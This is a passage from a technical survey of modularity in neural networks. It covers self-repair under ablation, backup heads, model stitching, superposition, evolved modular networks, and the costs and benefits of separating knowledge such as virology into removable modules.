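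A positive interaction means that the components need each other, as when one model knows a drug's dose and only another can multiply it.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure with the sign reversed, because it starts from the complete model and measures the damage from removing parts. In the table, removing A lowers the score by 3 points and removing B raises it by 2, so removing both should lower it by 1. It actually falls by 8, which is 7 more than expected.

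The measure also extends to larger groups of components, which can interact even when no pair within them seems to matter. Suppose a system has three components and needs only one of them to work. Removing any one or two has no effect, but the system fails if all three are removed. An engineer could test removing each component and each pair without finding this interaction.

### How fast the combinations grow

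With 20 components, there are 20 single removals and 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs. Each component can be on or off, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. If each test takes one second, the single removals take 20 seconds, the pairs take about three minutes, and the full set takes 12 days. With 40 components, the full set would take about 35,000 years.

Nobody can test every combination of components in a large system, so researchers choose which ones to try. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with each module alone and with all four on. Adversarial ablation searches for the combinations that do the most damage. Both are much better than testing only single components, but a search that finds no harmful combination doesn't prove that none exists.

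### When the rest of the network makes up the loss

Redundant components are common in language models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways, both based on the model's score for its preferred next token. This score, called a *logit*, is what the model converts into a probability. A layer's *direct effect* is how much its own output adds to that logit. Its *ablation effect* is how far the logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

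In most layers, ablation lowered the preferred token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes both that effect and anything that later layers would have used. Ablating the attention block in layer 18, for example, made the attention block in layer 20 contribute substantially more than usual. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit, also lowered it less.

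McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. It is more generally called *self-repair*. In the middle layers, self-repair restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer had contributed 1.0, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.3, so ablation would make the layer look less than a third as important as it was.

This model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which encourages the network to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training might sometimes damage parts of a network and have a similar effect.

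The Hydra experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on general training text and found self-repair in several families of models. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers that logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablation would therefore measure less than half of the head's contribution.

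The amount of repair varied greatly between heads, and even between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the repair was larger than the loss, and the model did better without the head. Therefore, an engineer can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a fixed number.

### Repair without a backup

Part of the repair comes from a rescaling step. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows.

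Suppose a token has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head reduces the divisor by about 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat this figure as a rough guide.

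Another part comes from components that normally offset the one removed. If head P adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron N responds by subtracting 0.7, together they add 0.3. Removing P also removes the signal N responds to, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect, but which neurons they are varies from one text to another. In one model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

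Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so single ablations can usually still find the most important ones. But single ablations are much less reliable for showing that a component is unimportant, which an engineer would need to know before removing it.

### Finding the backups

One of the best-studied examples is how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying "Mary" to the output. Gong and colleagues found that removing all three reduced the margin between the logits of the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads compensated by roughly tripling their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

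Gong and colleagues prove that a completely idle backup can give the same results as a useless component in every test of a single component in the intact model. Their method therefore measures the effect of ablating each candidate head twice, with and without the three main heads present, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows when the main heads are absent. This takes two tests for each of the other 141 heads instead of a test of every combination.

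The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. This suggests the method finds backups for particular heads, rather than heads that respond to any disturbance. When the researchers removed the main heads and also held the known backups at their usual outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response had been supporting the answer.

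The results were weaker elsewhere. In twelve tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the ranking usually agreed with a separate measure of repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires someone to decide which components to remove first, so researchers won't look for backups of components they don't suspect.

### Backups that were already active

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most of the components they studied were already responding to the signal that ablation removes, whereas the term "backup" suggests a component that does nothing until another fails. They gave four models (7 to 9 billion parameters) pairs of statements that differed in one fact, and asked whether each statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the signal that determined the answer.

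The researchers then varied the strength λ of those neurons' signal. At λ = 1 it is normal, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. For most later components, the contribution to the right answer followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

Suppose a component has an *own* value of 0.5 and a γ of −1.5. It normally contributes −1, which counts against the right answer. Without the signal it contributes 0.5, and with the signal reversed it contributes 2. Its response to the signal is the same in all three cases, but a researcher who looked only at the ablated model would think the component had switched on to help.

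Of the 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. If the same holds for other tasks, engineers could estimate how a network would respond to a damaged component before that component fails. So far Ahmad and colleagues have tested mainly one task, which has a one-word answer. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

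The same work shows a problem with setting a component to zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 5, doesn't distinguish the two. On the true statement, changing the activation from 6 to 5 removes the signal, and changing it to 4 reverses it. Setting it to 0 corresponds to a λ of −5, which reverses the signal at five times its normal strength. On the false statement, setting it to 0 amplifies the signal to five times its normal strength. An engineer who set the neuron to 0 to switch it off would instead send the later layers signals far outside their normal range.

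### When separate tests add up

Engineers in other fields use what they know about each part to reason about the whole, so they don't test every combination of parts. Suppose a thermometer is always within 1 degree of the true temperature, and a controller always switches the heater off when the thermometer reads above 25. Whenever the true temperature is above 26, the thermometer must read above 25, so the heater will be off. This holds for any thermometer and controller that meet these requirements, so nobody has to test each pair together.

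This reasoning needs three things:

- *Bounded inputs.* The thermometer's guarantee covers a stated range of temperatures, and the room stays within it.
- *A contract for each part.* The contract states what the part will do for every allowed input, rather than how it usually behaves on a sample.
- *Limited side channels.* The parts affect each other only through the connections in the contract. If the heater draws so much power that the thermometer reads low, both parts can pass their own tests and the room can still overheat.

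The interface test in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, described in the opening section, is a contract of this kind because it requires the receiver to handle every valid signal correctly.

The residual stream makes it difficult to test or replace one component of a transformer at a time. A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP blocks, and each can read the output of every earlier block, so 2,016 pairs of blocks could be connected. Changing one early block can therefore give many later blocks inputs outside the range they were tested on.

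The rescaling step lets blocks affect each other indirectly, even when they write in different places. Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0), which has a length of 5, and the model divides each number by that length. A later block that reads the first two numbers receives 0.6 and 0.8. If another component writes 12 in the third position, the length becomes 13, and the same block receives 0.23 and 0.31, less than half the original values, even though it doesn't read the third number.

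Guarantees about individual blocks also become weaker when many blocks are chained together. If each of 64 blocks can increase an incoming error by up to 10%, the final error is only guaranteed to be at most 1.1⁶⁴, or about 446, times the original. The real error may be far smaller, but an engineer who knows only the 10% limits can't rule out the worst case.

### Layers that correct each other

Neighbouring layers also develop a dependence in which each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this in five of seven families of open-weight models. The average similarity between the two layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. For example, if one layer writes (10, 0) and the next writes (−2, 9.8), their similarity is −0.2. The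 second layer cancels a fifth of the first layer's contribution and adds something new.

The next layer's correction also happens when the model runs normally, so ablation doesn't create it. In one model, the correction was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%, so it is learned rather than built into the architecture. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer counteracted it more strongly, which shows that the two layers are causally linked. The next layer almost entirely cancels some parts of the contribution and reinforces others.

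Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations and the next removes the wrong ones. When a model reads the "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write signals for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only millions. They haven't tested this explanation directly. If it is right, testing the first layer alone would count two of its three signals as errors even though the pair of layers works correctly, so a meaningful contract would have to cover the pair.

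GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern of correction, so correction between neighbouring layers can't be the only cause of self-repair. In models that do show the correction, it is another reason why a layer is a poor choice of replaceable part.

### Verification with smaller parts

Analyzing components separately is easier for classifiers, where each component can take the original input and score one class. Lee and colleagues require agreement near the decision boundary and call this requirement a contract. They report that when a network meets it, mathematical verification works much better on the small components than on the whole network.

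This shows a practical benefit of dividing a network into components, but the guarantee is weaker than the thermometer's. Lee and colleagues estimate from samples how closely their components match the original network, so a property proved for the components might not hold for the network on an input where the two differ. They also run the components side by side, so they don't have to specify what one transformer block must pass to the next.

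### Removing, updating and substituting

Replacing a component can mean three different things, and success at one doesn't show that the others will work.

*Removing* a component requires the rest of the system to work without it. Removal worked for GRAM's subject modules in models of up to 5 billion parameters and for data owners' experts in FlexOlmo, but in the 218-billion-parameter Command A+, only the Arabic experts could be removed without impairing the rest of the system.

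*Updating* a component means training it further, or training a new version from the same starting network, and then putting the result in the same place. Updating the code expert in BAR improved it with little effect on other skills, although the router needed some retraining.

*Substituting* means installing a component from a separately trained network. This is the hardest of the three because the two networks may represent the same information differently.

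EMO includes a small test of updating part of a model, which Wang and colleagues call preliminary. They took 32 of the 128 experts from each layer of their 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned them as a separate model, and put them back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it didn't perform as well as the 32-expert model by itself.

The fine-tuning itself probably didn't limit the result. In another experiment, fine-tuning a 32-expert subset raised its score on school mathematics problems from 11.7% to 27.5%, close to the full model's 27.8% after fine-tuning. A likelier explanation is that, in the full model, the router sometimes picks older experts over the updated ones. Suppose it gives an updated expert a probability of 0.3 and an older expert 0.4, and only one of them can run. In the subset, the older expert is absent, so the updated one runs. In the full model, the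 older one runs and some of the new training goes unused. Wang and colleagues' result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. They could test it by checking which experts run after the updated ones are put back, or by retraining only the router.

### Modules cut from trained classifiers

Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan tried replacing individual modules in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (2020). They took ordinary classifiers for small images, including images of handwritten digits, letters and clothing, and split each network into one module per class. The module for the digit 3, for instance, keeps the parts of the network needed to tell a 3 from anything else. To classify an image, the system runs all the modules and compares their outputs.

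Pan and Rajan then built new classifiers by combining modules from different networks, and replaced modules in existing classifiers without retraining the rest. The resulting classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary networks trained for the same tasks. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2022), they extended the approach to convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images.

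The replacements work because each module computes its answer directly from the image. The modules never exchange activations, so it doesn't matter that different networks store information differently. But their scores have to be comparable. Suppose a module for 3 gives real 3s a score of 0.7. A new module for 8 gives real 8s 0.95 and everything else 0.8 or less, so it can pass its own test with a threshold of 0.9. If it gives some 3s a score of 0.8, the combined system will call them 8s.

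Test accuracy can miss errors of this kind, a criticism Lee and colleagues make of earlier work that divides classifiers by class. Dividing a classifier by class also requires a fixed list of classes. A language model has no equivalent list, and text on one subject can draw on many of its abilities at once.

### Joining parts of different networks

*Model stitching* joins the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B. A researcher puts a small adapter between them and trains only the adapter. The adapter is usually one matrix, so it can reorder, rotate, stretch or mix the signals.

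For the two rain forecasters in the opening section, the adapter only has to swap temperature and humidity:

(*x*₁, *x*₂) → (*x*₂, *x*₁).

A full matrix that maps the residual stream of one language model to that of another would have about 16.8 million weights if both streams were 4,096 numbers wide. If the models split text into different tokens, someone also has to decide which positions in one correspond to those in the other.

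In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found that image networks could often be joined with little loss of accuracy, even when they were trained in quite different ways. So two networks with incompatible signals haven't always learned different things. But each adapter fits only one pair of networks, so connecting the early layers of any of ten networks to the late layers of any other would take 10 × 9 = 90 adapters.

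*Relative representations* avoid training a new adapter for each pair. Moschella and colleagues introduced them in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). Both networks process the same set of reference inputs, called anchors, and each new input is described by its similarity to those anchors:

*r*(*x*) = (cos(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*₁)), …, cos(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*ₙ))).

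Here *h* gives a network's activations, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the anchors, and cos measures how closely two directions match. Suppose network A represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new image as (0.6, 0.8). The image's similarities to the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. If network B's activations are the same but rotated by 90 degrees, the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the image becomes (−0.8, 0.6). The coordinates have changed, but the similarities are still 0.6 and 0.8.

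A receiver trained on these similarities can work with either network. But it needs that training first, so this is closer to designing an interface in advance than to adapting an ordinary network later. The method is exact only when the networks differ by a rotation, a reflection or an overall change of scale. If network B instead doubled the first number and left the second unchanged, the similarities would be about 0.83 and 0.55, and the receiver would treat the image as a different one. Moschella and colleagues tested the method on classification and on reconstructing inputs, which are much narrower tasks than writing text.

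### What a successful join proves

High accuracy after stitching shows that the early layers supply enough information for the task and that the adapter can put it in a usable form, but the old and new parts may still do different things.

Suppose network A detects only the grass that cows usually stand on, while network B recognises cows by their shape. A researcher uses an adapter to join A's early layers to B's late layers, and trains the adapter on ordinary photographs. The adapter learns to turn A's signal for grass into B's signal for a cow's shape. If 95% of the cows in the test photographs stand on grass and the other animals don't, the joined network will recognise 95% of the cows. But it will miss a cow on a beach that network B would have recognised.

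The researcher could detect this difference by testing the model on photographs in which shape and background disagree. Restricting the adapter to rotations would also limit how much it can do by itself, although a rotation could still turn one signal into another. The same problem applies to a language model's dispositions. If a developer replaces the early layers and checks only that the model still answers questions correctly, the developer won't know whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

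## Why ordinary training mixes functions, and what separation costs

Replacing part of a network would be much easier if training put each function in a separate part. Ordinary training does little to encourage this separation and discourages it in several ways.

### The loss ignores location

Suppose a two-layer network has to pass two numbers through unchanged. An engineer would give each number its own channel. The network could instead compute their sum and difference in the first layer, turning (3, 1) into (4, 2), and then halve the sum and difference of these results in the second layer, which gives (3, 1) again. Both networks have zero loss and therefore zero gradient, so training doesn't change either one.

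There are also far more mixed solutions than separate ones. Each layer has four weights, and for almost any choice of weights in the first layer, some second layer can undo the first. Separate channels need two of the four weights to be exactly zero. In the larger networks that Qian and colleagues trained on four unrelated functions, modular solutions make up a vanishingly small fraction of all solutions.

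The usual penalty on squared weights is also the same for both versions. With separate channels, each layer's weights are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and their squares add up to 2. The mixed version can use four weights of magnitude about 0.71 in each layer, and their squares also add up to 2.

Some parts of a network do favour certain directions. An MLP block applies a nonlinear step to each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could transform a representation of this kind, undo the transformation in the weights that read it, and have an identical model.

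### Lessons from simulated evolution

Biologists encountered this problem earlier. Metabolic networks and brains tend to be modular, but networks evolved in simulations usually are not. These simulations randomly change a population of networks and keep the best performers. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, a fixed goal usually leads to non-modular networks, and even a network that starts out modular quickly evolves connections that raise its score and reduce its modularity.

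Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon avoided this in 2005 by repeatedly changing the goal. Each new goal combined the same sub-goals differently, and the networks evolved a module for each sub-goal. When the goal changed, only the connections between modules had to change much. Kashtan and Alon suggest that changing goals lead the population to a region of the search space where good solutions to all the goals lie close together. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues worked out the mathematics of a simple case, including why changing goals can also speed up evolution.

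Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks without changing the goal. The networks took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether there was an object on both the left and the right. Half of the 100 runs selected for performance alone. The other half also selected for low connection cost, based on connection length.

| After 25,000 generations | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
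|---|---|---|
| Modularity score, *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

*Q* is higher when more connections lie inside modules than expected by chance. The modular networks also adapted faster. When the task changed to reporting an object on *either* side, networks evolved with a connection cost typically needed 3 generations to solve it, compared with 65 for the others.

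Clune and colleagues then searched for the best network at every combination of modularity and connection cost. They found networks that performed perfectly throughout this range, including many with low modularity and high connection costs, so selecting for performance alone didn't favor modular networks. But the connection cost also raised *Q* on a task that required all eight pixels together and had no separate parts, so a modular wiring diagram doesn't prove that the modules have separate functions. In later simulations in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), the same kind of cost also produced hierarchies of modules.

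### What gradient training finds

Language models learn from gradients rather than random mutation, so the evolutionary results may not carry over. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules in networks trained the usual way. They froze a trained network, gave every weight an on/off switch, and trained the switches to keep only the weights needed for one task.

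A network that had learned to add and multiply used partly different weights for the two operations, mainly in its middle layers. The researchers then trained networks to do two additions, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, each with separate inputs and outputs. The networks learned addition twice, although one adder would have been enough. Removing the weights for the first sum from a simple feedforward network cut its accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20%, but accuracy on the second sum was still 94%.

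Csordás and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a network to reuse the same weights to add two different pairs of numbers because both pairs have to reach those weights in the same form. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving data, so the weights that move a number also tend to change how the network represents it. In their experiments, whether two tasks shared weights depended more on having the same inputs and outputs than on being the same operation.

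This work supports the claim that networks divide into sub-circuits, but it found very little reuse of them, although Wang and colleagues' paper on treating weights as data cites it as evidence of both. A network with two adders is harder for an engineer to repair, because fixing the one used for *a* + *b* leaves any mistake in the other uncorrected.

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 models to test whether networks do better if they have modules from the start. Each task had between 2 and 32 rules, such as different ways of weighting and adding two numbers, and the input stated which rule to use. The modular networks had exactly one module per rule. For comparison, they also built a version that always sent each rule to its own module.

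This perfectly specialised version performed best in most comparisons and learned faster, especially when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks could have learned the same division of work but did not. Some modules went unused while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Choosing modules from the rule label alone, with the distracting numbers hidden, helped only partly. On average, the modular networks did slightly better than networks without modules.

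In the evolution experiments, tangled networks could be as good as modular ones. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, separation gave better results, but training still didn't produce it. They concluded that modular networks need further pressure to specialise. However, they used artificial tasks and didn't tune the training settings for each model, so better tuning might have helped.

Later researchers have found several such pressures, including EMO's document pools and the activation noise that Qian and colleagues used. Dropout also produced separate channels in the small networks with the four functions because, like the noise that worked, it adds more error to neurons with larger activations.

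### Overlap saves space

The networks in these experiments had room for separate modules. A language model has far more to store, and *superposition* lets it store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues used a toy model to show why this is useful. The model has to compress several features into fewer numbers and then recover them.

A network can store two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, in a single number, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. It can then read the first feature as *h* and the second as −*h*, replacing negative values with 0. This removes the interference between them unless both features are present, in which case they cancel out.

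If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, both are present at once in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases. The table compares the squared error with that of a network that uses *h* only for the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second.

| Features present | How often | *h* when shared | Error when shared | Error when reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
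| First only | 0.99% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.01% | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The average error is 0.0002 when the features share the number and 0.01, or 50 times as large, when the number is reserved for one of them. In general, if each feature is present with probability *p*, the average error is 2*p*² with sharing and *p* with reserving, so sharing gives the lower error whenever *p* is below a half. If each feature were present 80% of the time, the average error would be 1.28 with sharing and 0.8 with reserving.

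Elhage and colleagues saw this change in trained networks with two dimensions for five features. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon partly overlap, so each feature also produces a weaker false signal for its neighbours. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies this positive overlap as the harmful kind.

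The saving is much larger with more dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with *n*.

Real features aren't independent, which makes topic components even harder to build. Suppose two virology features are each present 1% of the time and always appear together. Sharing a number between them would give an error of 0.02, twice the error of reserving it for one of them. A virology feature and a cookery feature that never appear together can share a number with no error. The arrangement with the least error therefore tends to mix unrelated subjects, which topic components are meant to keep apart.

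The subjects developers worry about are also likely to be among the most mixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that common or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while overlapping rare or unimportant ones does less harm. Specialist subjects were rare in GRAM's training text.

A module can still use superposition internally, but it can only overlap features from its own subject, which interfere with each other more often. Giving every subject its own dimensions would therefore mean storing fewer features or using a larger network. GRAM avoids most of this tradeoff because it reserves neurons for each subject but lets all subjects share the residual stream. Sharing the stream may be one reason GRAM adds so little overhead, but it also means that signals between its parts can still overlap.

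Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far the toy results apply to real models. They hypothesise that real networks act like noisy versions of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, it may be possible to recover the larger, more orderly network, which is much of the hope behind parameter decomposition, but the network that runs is still the smaller, noisy one.

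### Ten subjects and one grammar

Even with unlimited space, separate subjects would need many of the same skills. Suppose a developer wants a component for each of ten subjects, and that grammar takes 20 million weights, arithmetic 5 million, and the facts of each subject 2 million.

- If every component has its own copy of everything, the network needs 10 × 27 = 270 million weights.
- If grammar and arithmetic sit in a common core, it needs 25 + 10 × 2 = 45 million.

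The copies make the network six times as large. They also learn more slowly, because each copy of the grammar is trained on only a tenth of the text. But each component is complete, so an engineer can test it alone and change it without affecting the other nine.

With a common core, the developer can remove a subject by deleting 2 million weights. But more than half of the network is in the core, and the developer learns little about it by testing the ten subject components. If the core's arithmetic is wrong, any attempt to repair it affects all ten subjects, for better or worse. The core could also contain a habit such as flattery, which switching off subjects wouldn't remove.

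GRAM, FlexOlmo and EMO all have a substantial core of this kind.

The core is the most widely used part of the network and the hardest to split into function components, such as one for grammar and another for arithmetic. Document labels don't help much, because nearly every document uses grammar, which leaves almost no text without it to train the rest of the network on. Parameter decomposition doesn't help much either, because it relies on parts being idle some of the time.

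The double-addition experiment suggests that a network might not put a common skill in the core, even if that would be efficient. If two subjects reach the skill by different routes, the network might learn it twice, leaving the developer with both a large core and hidden copies of the skill.

### Subjects without borders

In the examples so far, each fact belongs to one subject, but vaccine and weapons work rely on many of the same facts.

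Suppose vaccine work needs 100 facts, weapon work needs 80, and 60 are needed for both. If a developer removes everything useful for weapons, vaccine researchers lose 60 of their 100 facts. If the developer keeps everything useful for vaccines, someone trying to make a weapon still has 60 of the 80. The developer can remove the 20 facts that only weapon work needs without harming vaccine work, but this only works if those facts are essential and hard to find elsewhere.

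This overlap is a property of biology, so better training can't remove it. Training can only let the developer choose which losses to accept. If only vetted users can access a GRAM module, the developer decides which users get access rather than judging each fact, and the module can be as broad as necessary. However, an unvetted medical student also loses access to the overlapping facts.

Smaller modules would reduce that loss. A developer might separate the study of immune responses from laboratory methods for growing viruses. But many papers cover both, so the labels become less reliable. There are also more combinations to test, because ten small modules that can each be included or removed have 1,024 possible combinations.

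Even simple categories overlap inside a network. Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that an image classifier used only for aeroplanes. The classifier then tended to mistake aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. The three classes share the weights that detect that background. Some categories are much easier to separate, such as different languages, but dangerous biology uses the same words as the rest of biology.

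### Later training reaches every weight

Most of the components described so far come from *pretraining*, where the model learns to predict text. Post-training, which includes instruction tuning and often reinforcement learning, can then change any weight unless developers restrict the updates.

Instruction tuning can weaken the separation that routing created, as the tiny network from the section on gradient routing shows. After routing, its shared weight *c* was 1 and its virology weight *m* was 2, and it added them to predict 3. Suppose instruction tuning then includes a more detailed virology answer, for which the right output is 4. Without a mask, both weights rise by the same amount, to 1.5 and 2.5. Switching off the virology module now leaves 1.5 instead of 1, so some of the new virology has gone into the shared part.

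The developer could keep the mask and freeze *c*. Then *m* rises to 3 and nothing leaks. But the same example may also teach the model to give short answers or to refuse a dangerous request. If only the virology module learns this, the model loses that behavior when the developer switches the module off. If all the modules stay on throughout instruction tuning, the core may come to depend on them, as GRAM's core did in pretraining when it always trained with a module present.

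Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell which functions an update trains. The model might solve a programming problem with correct arithmetic, clumsy code and a little flattery, and get one reward for the whole attempt. The update makes all three more likely, whichever component produced them. Labeling the attempt "programming" wouldn't separate the arithmetic from the flattery.

Evolved modular networks lost their modularity when selection continued towards a fixed goal. Gradient training may behave differently, and instruction tuning is short compared with pretraining, but there is still no reason to expect a separation to last if later training doesn't maintain it.

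Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning among GRAM's open questions. BAR is an encouraging partial test, because its researchers could still upgrade one expert at a time after instruction tuning and, for some experts, reinforcement learning. But they couldn't keep all the shared layers frozen. They were also adding skills, where a small leak matters much less than when a developer wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of the core.

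Freezing weights also uses up a network's capacity. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of image tasks and froze the weights each one used. Each new task mostly took unused weights instead of sharing old ones, even though it could have reused much of the same computation. The tasks began to share weights in a layer only when it had no unused ones left, which happened first in the small output layer.

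### The case that separation pays for itself

However, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* that separation can save a great deal of training data.

Suppose a function has six inputs, and a learner needs to see about ten values of each to know how the function behaves. If the inputs can interact in any way, the learner has a million combinations to cover. But if the function is a sum of six separate functions with one input each, six modules can each learn one of them from the same small set of examples, without seeing every combination.

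Boopathy and colleagues make this precise for networks of the form

*ŷ*(*x*) = (1/√*K*) × [*ŷ*₁(*U*₁ᵀ*x*) + … + *ŷ*_K(*U*_Kᵀ*x*)],

where *x* is the full input, *K* is the number of modules, and each *U* selects the few directions in the input that its module can see. In their theory, an ordinary network needs exponentially more examples as the input gains dimensions. For the modular network, the number doesn't depend on the size of the full input, only on how much each module sees.

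The argument needs strong assumptions. The task must have the same modular structure as the network, each module must need only a narrow part of the input, and the answer must be the sum of the modules' outputs. A drug dose, for example, may be calculated by multiplying milligrams per kilogram by body weight. That product can't be written as a function of one number plus a function of the other, so a single module has to see both. The theory also treats the network as a linear function of its weights, which is a common simplification but isn't true of real networks.

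The larger difficulty is finding the modules. On the main test, which used sums of sine waves, a modular network that started from random weights needed more examples than an ordinary one. The researchers therefore added a step before training that searches for the input directions each module should use. The search favors directions that let small weights fit the training data, on the assumption that wrong directions make fitting harder. With this step, the modular network did better than both the ordinary network and the modular one that started from random weights.

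It also did best on a test that joined several small photographs into one input and asked for the class of each. Each module learned to process one photograph, and the network could handle combinations of classes that were absent from its training. On a variation of the sine-wave task, the average error was 1.30 for the ordinary network, 0.56 for the plain modular one and 0.39 for the modular one with the added step. But even the improved method needed more data as the inputs grew, contrary to the theory. Boopathy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training.

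Qian and colleagues, a team that shares a senior researcher with this one, explain why finding the structure can take so much data. To learn that an output doesn't depend on a certain input, a network needs examples that lie close together in *all* the inputs, because these show what changes when that input does. If each of four inputs has ten intervals, examples might fall in any of 10,000 regions. With the structure built in, a network would have four one-input problems and might need only about ten examples in total. Much of this reduction in data therefore depends on someone or something supplying the modules, which people can do for joined photographs but not for language in general.

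Larger models haven't shown this kind of saving. Given the same data, neither EMO nor FlexOlmo did better overall than its ordinary counterpart. But neither is a fair test of the theory, because their experts take the whole residual stream as input and the theory requires narrow inputs. Boopathy and colleagues speculate that attention already gives transformers some of the benefit, because it can select a small part of the input. If so, part of the success of ordinary language models may come from a form of modularity that doesn't give engineers replaceable parts.

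### Who pays and who gains

Unless such savings appear in large models, modular training requires extra compute and work up front. SGTM's removable biology module carried a compute penalty of about 5 or 6%, and the developer also has to label text, choose subjects early and test more configurations.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. Suppose an ordinary training run costs 100 units and modules add 6. A company that would have trained one model with virology for vetted laboratories and another without it for the public saves 94 units. A company that would have sold everyone the same model, with refusal training and filters, spends 6 units more, but it relies less on refusals and filters, which Roland and colleagues point out have to be retuned for every release.

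Developers also have commercial reasons to build components they can remove or update. Data owners can withdraw from a model like FlexOlmo, so the developer may get data it couldn't have bought. BAR lets one team improve its expert without repeating everyone else's training. Neither benefit depends on anyone understanding what is inside the components.

Readable components have a weaker commercial case. OpenAI's sparse models needed far more compute than ordinary ones, and much of the benefit would go to auditors, regulators and people a faulty model might harm. If only one developer paid for readable components, its model would be much weaker than its competitors' models, so it would probably do this only if a customer or a law required it.
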